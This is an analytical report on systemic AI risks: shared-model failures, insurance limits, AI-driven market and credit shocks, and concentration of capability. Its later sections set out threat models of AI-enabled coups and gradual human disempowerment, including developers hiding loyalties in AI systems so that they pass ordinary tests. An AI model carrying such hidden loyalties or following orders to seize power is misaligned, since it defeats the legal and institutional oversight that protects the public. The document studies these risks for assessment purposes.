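The table shows the floor as a percentage of one user's variance, assuming that $\rho_s$ is 0.9.

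| Supplier shares | Herfindahl index | Floor if $\rho_d$ = 0.1 | Floor if $\rho_d$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.42 | 44% | 67% |
| Four equal suppliers | 0.25 | 30% | 60% |
| Ten equal suppliers | 0.10 | 18% | 54% |

Going from one supplier to ten cuts the floor by four fifths if different models rarely err together, but by only two fifths if they often do. Ross and colleagues found a correlation of just under one half between different models, which is close to the value in the last column. Ten suppliers are unlikely to have outages on the same day unless they rely on the same data centres, so adding a second supplier can protect very well against outages even when it protects only weakly against shared errors.

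Supplier lists can also hide dependence further up the chain. Suppose five firms each buy AI tools from a different vendor, which gives an index of 0.2. If three of those vendors build on the same underlying model, the true index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that individual firms can't see this dependence. A regulator can, if it collects the lists and traces each product back to its model and cloud provider. Shelby also proposes that firms classify each AI component by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it.

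Matching errors can reveal undisclosed links between models. Kim and colleagues found that, on one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Monitoring needs to cover errors as well as outages. Shelby describes a credit model that keeps scoring applications on time but becomes less accurate because the bank has begun lending to a new kind of customer. A change to the underlying model could have the same effect at every bank that uses it, and a system that checks only whether the service is running would miss it. Even good measures of dependence show only what could go wrong together, so establishing whether shared models have made banks' losses move together requires data from the banks.

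### Why insurers struggle to price it

Insurance works best when a few policyholders have losses in any given year and the rest don't. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects $100 million in claims a year, so it must charge each firm at least $10,000. If the losses are independent, claims will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million, and a small reserve is enough.

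If all the losses instead come from one shared model with a 1% chance of failing each year, expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. To cover that year, it needs $9.9 billion in capital on top of its premiums. If holding that capital costs 8% a year, the premium rises from $10,000 to about $89,000, and few firms would pay that to cover an expected loss of $10,000.

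In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged the risk of correlated failure against six standard criteria for insurability. It fails three of them because the losses aren't independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and the premium would be unaffordable. It does better on the other three because such failures are random and mostly outside the policyholders' control, and suppliers' incident records give some idea of how likely they are.

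The same study compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products explicitly covered false output or declining accuracy at a single firm, but none covered the build-up of losses across many policyholders when a shared model fails. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, which could differ from the actual contracts.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause thousands of claims at once, because they have long records of storms and can tie a payment to a measured wind speed. Leung and colleagues argue that AI has no equivalent yet. A bond that paid out after a 12-hour outage would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave bad answers for a month.

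A government guarantee like the one for terrorism in the United States could cover the largest losses, but they think one is unlikely before a major incident. For now, they expect insurers to cap their total payout for any one supplier's failure or to exclude such failures. Firms that rely on the same model would then bear most of the loss themselves, all at the same time.

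## How changed expectations of AI reach markets, credit and jobs

Investors can lose money on AI even when every model works as intended, because share prices depend on profits companies haven't earned yet. Each advance in capability changes estimates of those profits, and a sharp revision in either direction is a shock. If AI earns less than expected, AI companies, their shareholders and their lenders lose money. If it advances faster than expected, the firms and workers it replaces lose income, and some can't repay their loans.

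### Why small revisions move prices so much

In the simplest model of a share price, next year's dividend is $D$, dividends grow at a rate $g$ forever, and investors require a return of $r$. The share is then worth

$$P=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

If next year's dividend $D$ is $1, $r$ is 8% and $g$ is 5%, the share is worth about $33. If a striking new AI model persuades investors that growth will be 6%, the price rises to $50. If they instead expect 2.5%, it falls from $33 to about $18, or by 45%. Next year's dividend is the same in each case. No company grows at one rate forever, but share prices are still sensitive to expected growth, especially those of companies whose profits lie mostly in the future.

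Share prices can fall even if AI succeeds. In remarks quoted by Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said "Everybody's priced to be a winner" and added that the market could overestimate returns even if they were positive.

Investors could change their minds for several reasons. The ECB thinks that worries about financing or competition from cheaper models could challenge current valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Bailey has also warned of delayed profits and weakening public trust. At a required return of 8%, a two-year delay in all profits is enough on its own to cut a company's value by 14%.

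### Concentrated share indices

By late June 2026, AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's shares, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report*, which gives all these figures. American AI companies are therefore about a quarter of the world stock market, and anyone whose pension tracks a global index has a large stake in them.

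If AI shares fell by 60% and other shares didn't move, the S&P 500 would fall by 30%. In 2022 the same fall in AI shares would have lowered the index by 15%. Other shares would probably fall too, since they are also expensive. Even excluding the 30 companies most affected by AI, the Bank's preferred measure of what American shares earn compared with bonds was near its lowest since 2007.

In its figure of one half, the Bank counts a company as AI-related if it belongs to a basket built from the holdings of AI-focused funds. The basket includes companies such as Alphabet, which has a large advertising business and would survive a collapse in demand for chatbots. Much less than half of the index's value therefore depends on AI revenue, although half of the index is exposed to a change in investor sentiment about AI.

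### Investors who use borrowed money

Suppose a hedge fund has $100 of its own money and borrows $200 to hold $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, it loses $30 and has $70 of its own money left against $270 of shares. To return to $3 of shares for each $1 of its own money, it must sell $60 of shares. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds with similar holdings then have to sell too.

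The Bank's July report found that hedge funds' balances with the banks that finance their share trading had grown around 40% in a year, to a record. The funds had also concentrated their holdings, notably in semiconductor companies. The main American index of semiconductor shares had risen 97% since January.

Some exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy like a share, also use leverage. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return has to buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Leveraged share funds in the United States held about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary ones. If the $200 billion were all investors' own money in twofold funds, a 10% fall in the shares they hold would force them to sell about $40 billion of shares that day. The funds are small relative to the market, but they all trade in the same direction.

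In November, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England concluded that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified recent market moves, but that spillovers to other markets were limited. This is decent evidence that such cuts can amplify market moves, and that the financial system can withstand a large fall in AI shares. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, funds might sell government bonds to cover their losses.

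### Data centres built with debt

Losses on debt spread further than losses on shares. Shareholders who lose money are poorer, but the loss itself does not create a debt to anyone else, while a lender with bad loans may be unable to pay its own creditors.

Until 2025 the big AI companies could pay for their investment mostly from their own income, but then the cost outgrew that income. In December 2025 analysts expected the five "hyperscalers" (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 they had raised that forecast to more than $1 trillion.

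At the end of 2025 these five companies had issued only 3% of outstanding American investment-grade debt, the safer kind of corporate bond. The Bank thought the modest stock of AI debt had helped contain the risk. But the hyperscalers accounted for more than 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. In high-yield bonds, which are riskier, AI companies made up 1% of the main index at the end of 2025 but 41% of new borrowing, excluding refinancing, in 2026. If AI companies keep borrowing at anything like this pace, their share of outstanding debt won't stay small enough to be reassuring.

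Dina (2026), in *'Not everybody always wins'*, puts AI debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion by the start of October. In November the Bank estimated that the hyperscalers alone would issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year, over twice the previous year's total. The AI industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government.

Debt can also outlast the assets it paid for, since much of it runs for more than ten years and AI chips have short and uncertain lives. Suppose a company borrows $100 million to buy chips and repays the principal in equal instalments over ten years. If the chips are worthless after five years, the company still owes $50 million. So far, most of the long-term debt has paid for buildings rather than chips, which limits the problem, though a building that can't house the latest chips also loses value. JP Morgan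 estimates that chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come from outside the two companies. The chips are real and may earn a great deal later, but an investor who reads the sales figure as evidence of independent demand will value both companies too highly. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer at the same time.

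The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) says this circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge. This affects measurement as well as risk, because revenue growth is one of the main figures analysts use to check whether AI valuations make sense.

### Borrowing that stays off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also have a separate company borrow the money, build the data centre and lease it to the hyperscaler. The separate company owes the debt, but the lenders rely on the hyperscaler's lease payments and often on its guarantee. The hyperscaler's balance sheet therefore looks stronger than its obligations would suggest.

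The Bank of England estimated in November that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the total includes issued debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Possible losses are smaller than this total, because most leases and purchases buy something useful and a guarantor pays only if the borrower defaults. The harder problem is that banks and funds may not know how much of this risk they hold. A pension fund could own AI shares, a bond backed by data-centre rents and a stake in a private credit fund (which lends to companies directly), and count them as three different investments without recognising that all three may depend on AI.

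European investors have become more exposed as American technology companies have begun to borrow in euros, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB worries more about banks' strong links with investment funds and other non-banks than about the direct effect on banks of a fall in AI assets, which it thinks would be small.

### The Bank of England's scenario

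In its July report, the Bank worked through a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters. Corporate credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points. The dollar weakens persistently, and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points.

Although the shock starts in the stock market, wider credit spreads account for about 50% of the fall in output, or 1.1 points, and lower share prices for about 36%, or 0.8 points. The remaining 0.3 points come through other channels. A company that has to refinance a £10 million loan would pay £350,000 a year more in interest, even if it has nothing to do with AI, and might cancel an investment or cut jobs.

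The Bank judged British banks resilient because they had withstood economic damage at least as great in its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which calculate banks' losses under a severe scenario. The banks also started from a fairly strong position. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Bailey told members of Parliament in July that neither household nor corporate debt was stretched.

This argument is reasonable but indirect, because the earlier tests covered recessions of similar depth, which might not hit the same borrowers as an AI crash would. A bank with large loans to data centres, or to funds that hold AI debt, could lose more in an AI crash than in an ordinary recession that reduces national output by the same amount. The Bank also warns that firms may find it difficult to know their full exposure to AI companies.

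The scenario also assumes that investors go on trading American and British government bonds normally, even as public debt rises relative to GDP. The Bank acknowledges that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure. Investors currently expect AI to raise growth and make public debt easier to carry, so disappointment about AI would also worsen the outlook for government finances. For example, a government with debt equal to its annual GDP, a 4% interest rate and enough tax revenue to cover its other spending can keep its debt ratio steady if the economy grows by 4%. If growth turns out to be 3%, the ratio rises by about one percentage point a year.

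Conditions have worsened since July. The Bank of England reported in November that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and that AI investment may be helping to push interest rates up. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but judged that the British financial system had been resilient. The 45% fall was simulated, and the real falls so far have had much milder effects.

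### If AI advances faster than expected

The July scenario covers only the case in which AI disappoints investors, and the Bank explicitly left the effects on the labour market for later work. If AI instead does more than people expect, the first losses fall on companies that sell what AI can now do cheaply. Their revenue falls, then their share prices fall, and the years of steady income that banks lent against disappear.

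According to the Bank's July report, new AI releases in the first quarter of 2026 led investors to reconsider whether some software companies' business models could last. The report doesn't estimate how much of the movement in share prices the releases caused. An event study could do so by comparing how the shares moved around a release with how they usually move relative to the market. Suppose software shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 2%, they would be expected to fall by 2.4%, so a 9% fall leaves 6.6 percentage points unexplained. The estimate depends on dating the news correctly, which is difficult because investors often guess what a release will contain before it happens.

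A share index can fail to show a shock that raises some share prices and lowers others. If AI companies make up half of the S&P 500 and their shares rise by 20% while all the others fall by 20%, the index doesn't move, and a regulator who watched only the index would miss the shock.

Job losses are the slower route by which AI could harm banks. Suppose a bank has 1,000 mortgages of £200,000 each. If 50 of the borrowers lose their jobs to AI, 20 of these default, and the bank loses a fifth of each defaulted loan, it loses £800,000, or 0.4% of its lending. If many homes come up for sale at once and the bank loses two fifths of each defaulted loan, the loss doubles to 0.8%. A sound bank would survive either loss. But people without work also spend less, so shops and restaurants start to miss payments too. Lenders may have underestimated the risk from AI job losses, because the people most exposed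 include well-paid office workers, whom banks usually treat as safe borrowers.

Governments lose revenue at the same time. If the displaced workers had earned 2% of all wages, and taxes on wages supply half of government revenue, revenue falls by 1%, and the government also pays more in unemployment benefits. Taxes on the profits of successful AI companies could make up for the loss, but many of those companies pay most of their tax in another country.

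In March 2026 the Bank of England was planning to model an AI shock of this kind and considering whether to add a surge in household and company defaults to its bank stress tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026). By October, Claims Journal reports, turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next exercise covering the whole financial system, but no decision had been made. The current exercise covers private markets and should finish in 2027. It includes AI, but again in a scenario where AI disappoints, with valuations falling and development held back. The case for the displacement shock therefore still rests mostly on argument, and the shock has been modelled far less than the fall in share prices.

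Labour-market data can't yet show whether AI is displacing workers. In November a Bank of England rate-setter called the British jobs market "stuck in low gear" as employers cut back on hiring (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*). Young people have suffered most. Early displacement by AI might look like this, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. But expensive energy and high interest rates, both of which Britain had in 2026, would also make employers hire less.

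### Whether slow adoption gives people time to adjust

Firms have been slow to get much out of AI, which is the best reason to doubt a sudden displacement shock. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that British companies surveyed by the Bank estimate AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% in three years. At that rate, a team that handled 200 jobs a month would now handle 201. The Bank calculates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024.

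At that speed, the economy can adjust without a wave of defaults. If a firm needs 0.5% fewer staff each year and 3% retire or leave, it can shrink without dismissing anyone. Banks can adjust their lending gradually, and some already consider how AI could affect a business before they approve a loan. The Bank's July report gives reasons why adoption might stay slow. Long chains of automated work can be expensive to run, and managers want to see reliable results before they rebuild a process around them.

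These figures are managers' estimates for the past three years. Much of that period came before the models of 2026, so a three-year average would hide any recent acceleration. An economy-wide average can also hide severe losses in a few occupations. Lenders to software companies had to worry in early 2026 about what AI might do, well before it had much effect on national productivity.

Slow adoption may be comfortable for an accountant with a mortgage, but it would hurt AI investors and could ruin a company that borrowed to build data centres. AI share prices reflect an expectation that businesses will adopt the technology widely and pay well for it. The ECB's November review warns that markets remain vulnerable to disappointing news about the rate and form of adoption. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) treats this as a general hazard of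 AI, in which finance grows faster than the productivity that is supposed to pay for it. That framework is conceptual and untested, but the British figures fit it well.

If only the speed of adoption changes, the two shocks offset each other, and a bank that lends to both the accountant and the data centre is partly protected. But if cheaper models drive down the price of AI, firms could adopt it faster while the companies that paid for the data centres earn less. The accountant and the data centre might then default in the same year.

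## When a few actors hold most of the capability

Governments normally survive outages, cyberattacks and market crashes and can deal with them. AI could also damage political order itself, the arrangements through which states hold each other in check and citizens restrain or remove their rulers. One state or company might get so far ahead in AI that it could overpower the rest, or frighten them into acting rashly. A small group might use AI to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Or institutions might gradually stop depending on people, and then stop serving them. Nobody has seen any of these scenarios happen from start to finish, so an assessor has to test them one premise at a time.

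### A lead large enough to overpower rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Some writers think a country could gain one by being the only owner of AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Their argument needs four premises:

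1. One state or developer gets ahead of the others.
2. It stays ahead until its AI is far more capable than today's.
3. It turns the lead into military or economic strength that rivals can't match, even with nuclear weapons.
4. It uses that strength to impose its will.

Researchers can measure the size of AI leads and some of what sustains them. They have no data on whether such a lead could enable an actor to defeat a nuclear-armed state, but doing so looks very hard. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is 13%. At 99.9% per warhead, it is 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one gets through and could destroy a city.

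Rival governments may fear that the leader in AI will use its advantage to undermine their country's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". A rival that believes the leader could do this may act rashly even if the leader never could. Suppose a government rates the harm of being trampled at 100, and thinks that sabotaging the leader's data centres now would certainly prevent it but would bring a harm of 30. Sabotage is then the better choice for that government if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%, whatever the leader intends.

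When capability grows faster, a lead of a given length produces a larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every $d$ months, a lead of $m$ months makes the leader $2^{m/d}$ times as capable as its nearest rival. A four-month lead gives a factor of 1.5 when the doubling time is seven months, 2.2 when it is 3.6 months, and 16 when it is one month. The lead may also lengthen if the leader's models speed up its own research. Concentration determines which other actors could resist the leader. If five developers in several countries have similar capability, none of them can easily overpower the other four.

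### How quickly rivals catch up

Most models have led only briefly so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year, according to the news site The Decoder. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Companies may lead for longer than their models do, because a company stays ahead when it replaces its own top model with a better one.

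Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. They have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate, according to Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). The lag in cyber capabilities seems to be longer. AISI put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

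These figures depend a good deal on the method. Epoch AI also expresses the four-month lag as a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One reason, scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is that new models arrive in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 148 in January, its successor scores 153 in April, and an open model scores 150 in July. The open model's lag is three months if measured from the April model and six months if measured from the January one.

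The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

Still, all these estimates are under a year, which is the best evidence against a lasting lead. But they come from a period when imitators could use and study the leaders' products. A developer that kept its best models to itself would be harder to copy, and a state that seized the developer might insist that it do so.

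### Who has the computing power

Imitators can match a model's quality without having as many chips to run it on. If two countries have equally good models but one has seven times as many chips, it can run about seven times as many copies to design weapons or search for software flaws.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei will probably produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Chinese figures are uncertain because smuggled chips aren't officially reported. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, but its range for the smuggled amount is wide, from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.6 million.

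Computing power is less concentrated among the leading developers. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in the same unit.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
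| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The Herfindahl index for these five shares is 0.22, compared with 0.20 for five equal developers. On this measure, no developer is close to dominating the others. However, all five are American, and a government that directed them jointly would control all five shares.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owners can refuse to renew a lease, and some compete with the companies that rent from them. SpaceX, for example, competes with Anthropic and also rents it some of its capacity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds that concentration rises further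 upstream, so counting only model developers will miss some of the most powerful positions.

The supply of chips is another reason to doubt that a lead could quickly turn into overwhelming power, because better software doesn't build factories or power stations. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer uses a tenth of the world's supply, and its computing power grows fourfold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold. It would need two thirds of the supply after four years and more than all of it after five. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips.

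This objection is strong against a sudden takeover by a company that has only better software. It is weaker against a state that already has most of the chips, because the same chip shortage slows everyone's growth, which keeps existing shares roughly the same and stops rivals from catching up.

### Power without officials and soldiers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders or overthrow whoever gives them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint. A leader might deploy AI systems that obey the leader personally, a developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that others then deploy, or a few people might keep the most powerful models for themselves.

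For a few actors to seize power using AI, the AI must be able to do the work of people who might refuse to help, and the actors must be able to make it follow illegal orders. Everyone else with power must also be too slow or too weak to stop them.

A plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot fails if anyone in it refuses or talks, and each person has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 0.6% with 100 officers and 77% with five insiders and many AI agents. These figures exaggerate the difference because real conspirators don't decide independently. Soldiers, for example, watch each other and tend to join the side they expect to win.

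Time horizons provide some data on whether AI can do the work. They show rapid progress in software and cyber tasks but much less about policing a hostile city, which also takes vehicles, weapons and people to repair them. There is also some data on exclusive access. In May, METR found a gap between unreleased and public models that put insiders about four or five months ahead of their own customers, assuming time horizons double every 3.6 months. Open-weight models trail the public ones by at least another four months on most estimates, so the best private model was probably eight months or more ahead of the best open-weight model.

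Outsiders can't check the private end of that range very well. According to Globaia's summary, METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave a higher figure for recent progress than Anthropic's own system card, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. METR also thought the public had to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. It is even harder to establish whether a deployed system has a hidden loyalty, because a system built to conceal one would pass ordinary tests.

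Courts, legislatures, developers' own rules and laws against coups may not prevent a coup if AI replaces the officials who enforce them. A court can't enforce its own judgments, so it relies on officials who obey it rather than the president. Automation could strengthen these checks, since a system that refuses every unlawful order would be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But if one person can change the system's instructions, that person can remove its refusals.

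The legal objection holds only where the law controls the systems in practice. An assessor can partly check this by asking how many people must agree before anyone can change the instructions of a police or military AI, whether those people answer to different institutions, and whether an outside body can inspect the result. If three bodies must all approve a change and a plotter has an independent 10% chance of capturing each, the chance of capturing all three is one in a thousand.

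If one company supplied AI to the army, the police and the tax office, someone plotting to seize power would have a single target. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, provided that they don't all build on the same model. Rapid growth in capability adds to the risk because institutions adapt slowly. If automated forces replace most soldiers in two years rather than twenty, the legislature may not have time to write rules for them, and the leader who is buying the forces may write the rules instead.

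### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process that needs no plotter and no sudden advance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function.
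3. If AI does the work more cheaply or better, competition will push firms and governments to use it.
4. People will then have less influence, and the systems will drift away from what people want.
5. Drift in one system will worsen drift in the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. Eventually people will be unable to command resources or change what happens to them.

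Their best evidence for the second premise comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by oil or similar income. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could put many countries in this position. Suppose wages are 60% of national income, and the state taxes wages at 30% and other income at 20%. Wages then supply 69% of the revenue. If the wage share fell to 20% and tax rates stayed the same, they would supply only 27%. The comparison with rentier states is only suggestive, because citizens who already have strong courts and elections when the new income arrives may keep them.

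Labour's share of national income is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite data showing that it has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century, so the displacement they describe had not appeared in the US figures when they wrote. But labour's share could be a late indicator. They include a simplified model, based on work by Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before the last task is automated. In this model, a regulator who relied on falling wages as a warning would not see one until late in the transition.

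Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want to measure AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the role of AI in policymaking, the courts and the security services. Governments would learn more from counting the tasks that staff could still take over than from counting the tasks delegated to AI. An agency that has delegated 1,000 tasks but could take them all back within a month is in a better position than one that has delegated 50 and dismissed everybody who knew how to do them. An agency could find out which tasks its staff can still do by switching the AI off for a day.

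In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the most serious objection to these scenarios, which is that their feedback only makes things worse. People lose jobs, influence and rights, and hardly anyone organises against it, although conflict and mobilisation have accompanied earlier technologies. Beliefs about AI also matter regardless of what it does, much as a rumour of insolvency can make a sound bank fail. Jedlička expects anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheavals of its own, perhaps before the technology arrives.

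The disagreement can be put in one line. Let $x_t$ be the influence people lose in year $t$, $a$ the rate at which losses breed further losses, and $b$ the rate at which resistance reduces them. Then

$$x_{t+1}=(1+a-b)\,x_t$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and there is no resistance ($b$ = 0), the annual loss grows sixfold in ten years. If $b$ is 0.25 instead, the loss shrinks by 40% over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate $a$ or $b$. Jedlička's historical cases and the American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in early 2026 are good evidence that $b$ is seldom zero, but neither shows that $b$ exceeds $a$.

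Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They reply that checks between institutions can work in either direction, as when the tobacco industry used its money to influence both the law and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people regain purchasing power but now depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. These examples show that resistance can fail, though not that it usually will. A better reply to Jedlička is that $b$ may decline. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, so people's leverage is greatest early on, before they have much reason to use it.

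Faster progress has two opposing effects on this mechanism. It gives people less time to learn how to resist new kinds of manipulation or to write new laws, but it also makes the losses easier to notice, and a sudden wave of dismissals is more likely to cause mass protests than a slow decline in hiring. Concentration adds less to the risk than one might expect. A few very rich companies can lobby more effectively than many small ones, but thousands of competing firms would still feel pressure to replace people, as would rival states. Breaking up the largest developers would do little to relieve that pressure.

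### When disruption becomes permanent

All three channels can cause terrible but temporary harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a harm catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. A coup that suspends a country's elections for ten years is a systemic failure, but not an existential one.

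*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints: everyone dies, survivors lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, or humanity loses meaningful influence over its future, possibly while living in comfort. Evidence for one step towards an endpoint isn't evidence for the next. For example, showing that AI could wreck the world's financial system doesn't show that survivors couldn't rebuild it.

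Their accounting can be written as

$$p=p_c(1-Q)+p_g$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, $Q$ is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if it happens, and $p_g$ is the probability of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe. Suppose $p_c$ is 10%, $Q$ is 99% and $p_g$ is 0.5%. The total is 0.6%, and most of it comes from gradual change, even though a catastrophe is twenty times as likely. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no values for these quantities, and the ones here are invented. They do show why an assessor can't leave out the second term just because nothing dramatic happens in it.

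To claim that a loss is permanent, one has to explain why every realistic way of recovering from it would keep failing. Showing that recovery won't happen by some date isn't enough, since it might happen later. A decisive strategic advantage is defined as lasting "indefinitely", so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the winner would survive succession disputes, internal splits and its own mistakes. Dictatorships have often fallen when their soldiers stopped obeying. The claim that AI could make a seizure of power permanent therefore requires AI to replace those soldiers for good, and is much stronger than the claim that AI could help a plotter through the first week.

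Delegation alone is weak evidence of gradual disempowerment, because people who delegate decisions remain in control if they can change the objectives, overrule the results or replace the decision-maker. Stronger evidence would be repeated failure to take decisions back after a legislature or an electorate has clearly tried. Even then, the assessor would have to show why later attempts would fail too.

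## Estimating how far a failure spreads and how channels combine

An assessor who has studied the channels separately still has to estimate how much of the system a failure would reach, and how likely several failures are to happen in the same year. The easiest methods use share prices, which are public and change daily. Network models need records of who depends on whom, simulations need a description of how firms and AI agents behave, and causal risk models need a probability for every step from capability to harm. An assessor can reasonably start with share prices and use the other methods where prices contain little information about the risk, as is often true for AI.

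### What share prices can show

Banks usually describe their own risk with value at risk (VaR). A firm's weekly VaR at the 1% level is the loss it should exceed in only one week in a hundred. VaR describes the firm in isolation. *CoVaR*, by Adrian and Brunnermeier, extends it to the risk to the whole financial system when that firm is in trouble. CoVaR is the system's VaR given the state of one firm. ΔCoVaR is the difference in the system's VaR between when the firm is having a one-in-a-hundred bad week and when it is having a median week.

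If returns follow a normal distribution, the formula is short:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoVaR}=z\,\sigma_s\,\rho$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the system's volatility, $\rho$ is the correlation between the firm's returns and the system's, and $z$ is 2.33, the number of standard deviations between the median and the worst 1%. With a correlation of 0.6 and a volatility of 2%, ΔCoVaR is 2.33 × 2% × 0.6, or about 2.8 percentage points. The system's VaR rises from 3.7% when the firm has a median week to 6.5% when the firm is in distress.

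The firm's own volatility doesn't appear in the formula. A small, volatile firm can have a large VaR and a small ΔCoVaR, and Adrian and Brunnermeier found that the two measures were only weakly related at the end of 2006. A regulator who judged firms by VaR alone would have misjudged which ones contributed most to systemic risk.

Splitting up a firm doesn't change its ΔCoVaR either. If a large bank becomes ten identical small banks, each has the same ΔCoVaR as the original, because all ten get into trouble together. This property is useful for measuring AI risk because a hundred small lenders that rely on one model could be as dangerous together as one large bank.

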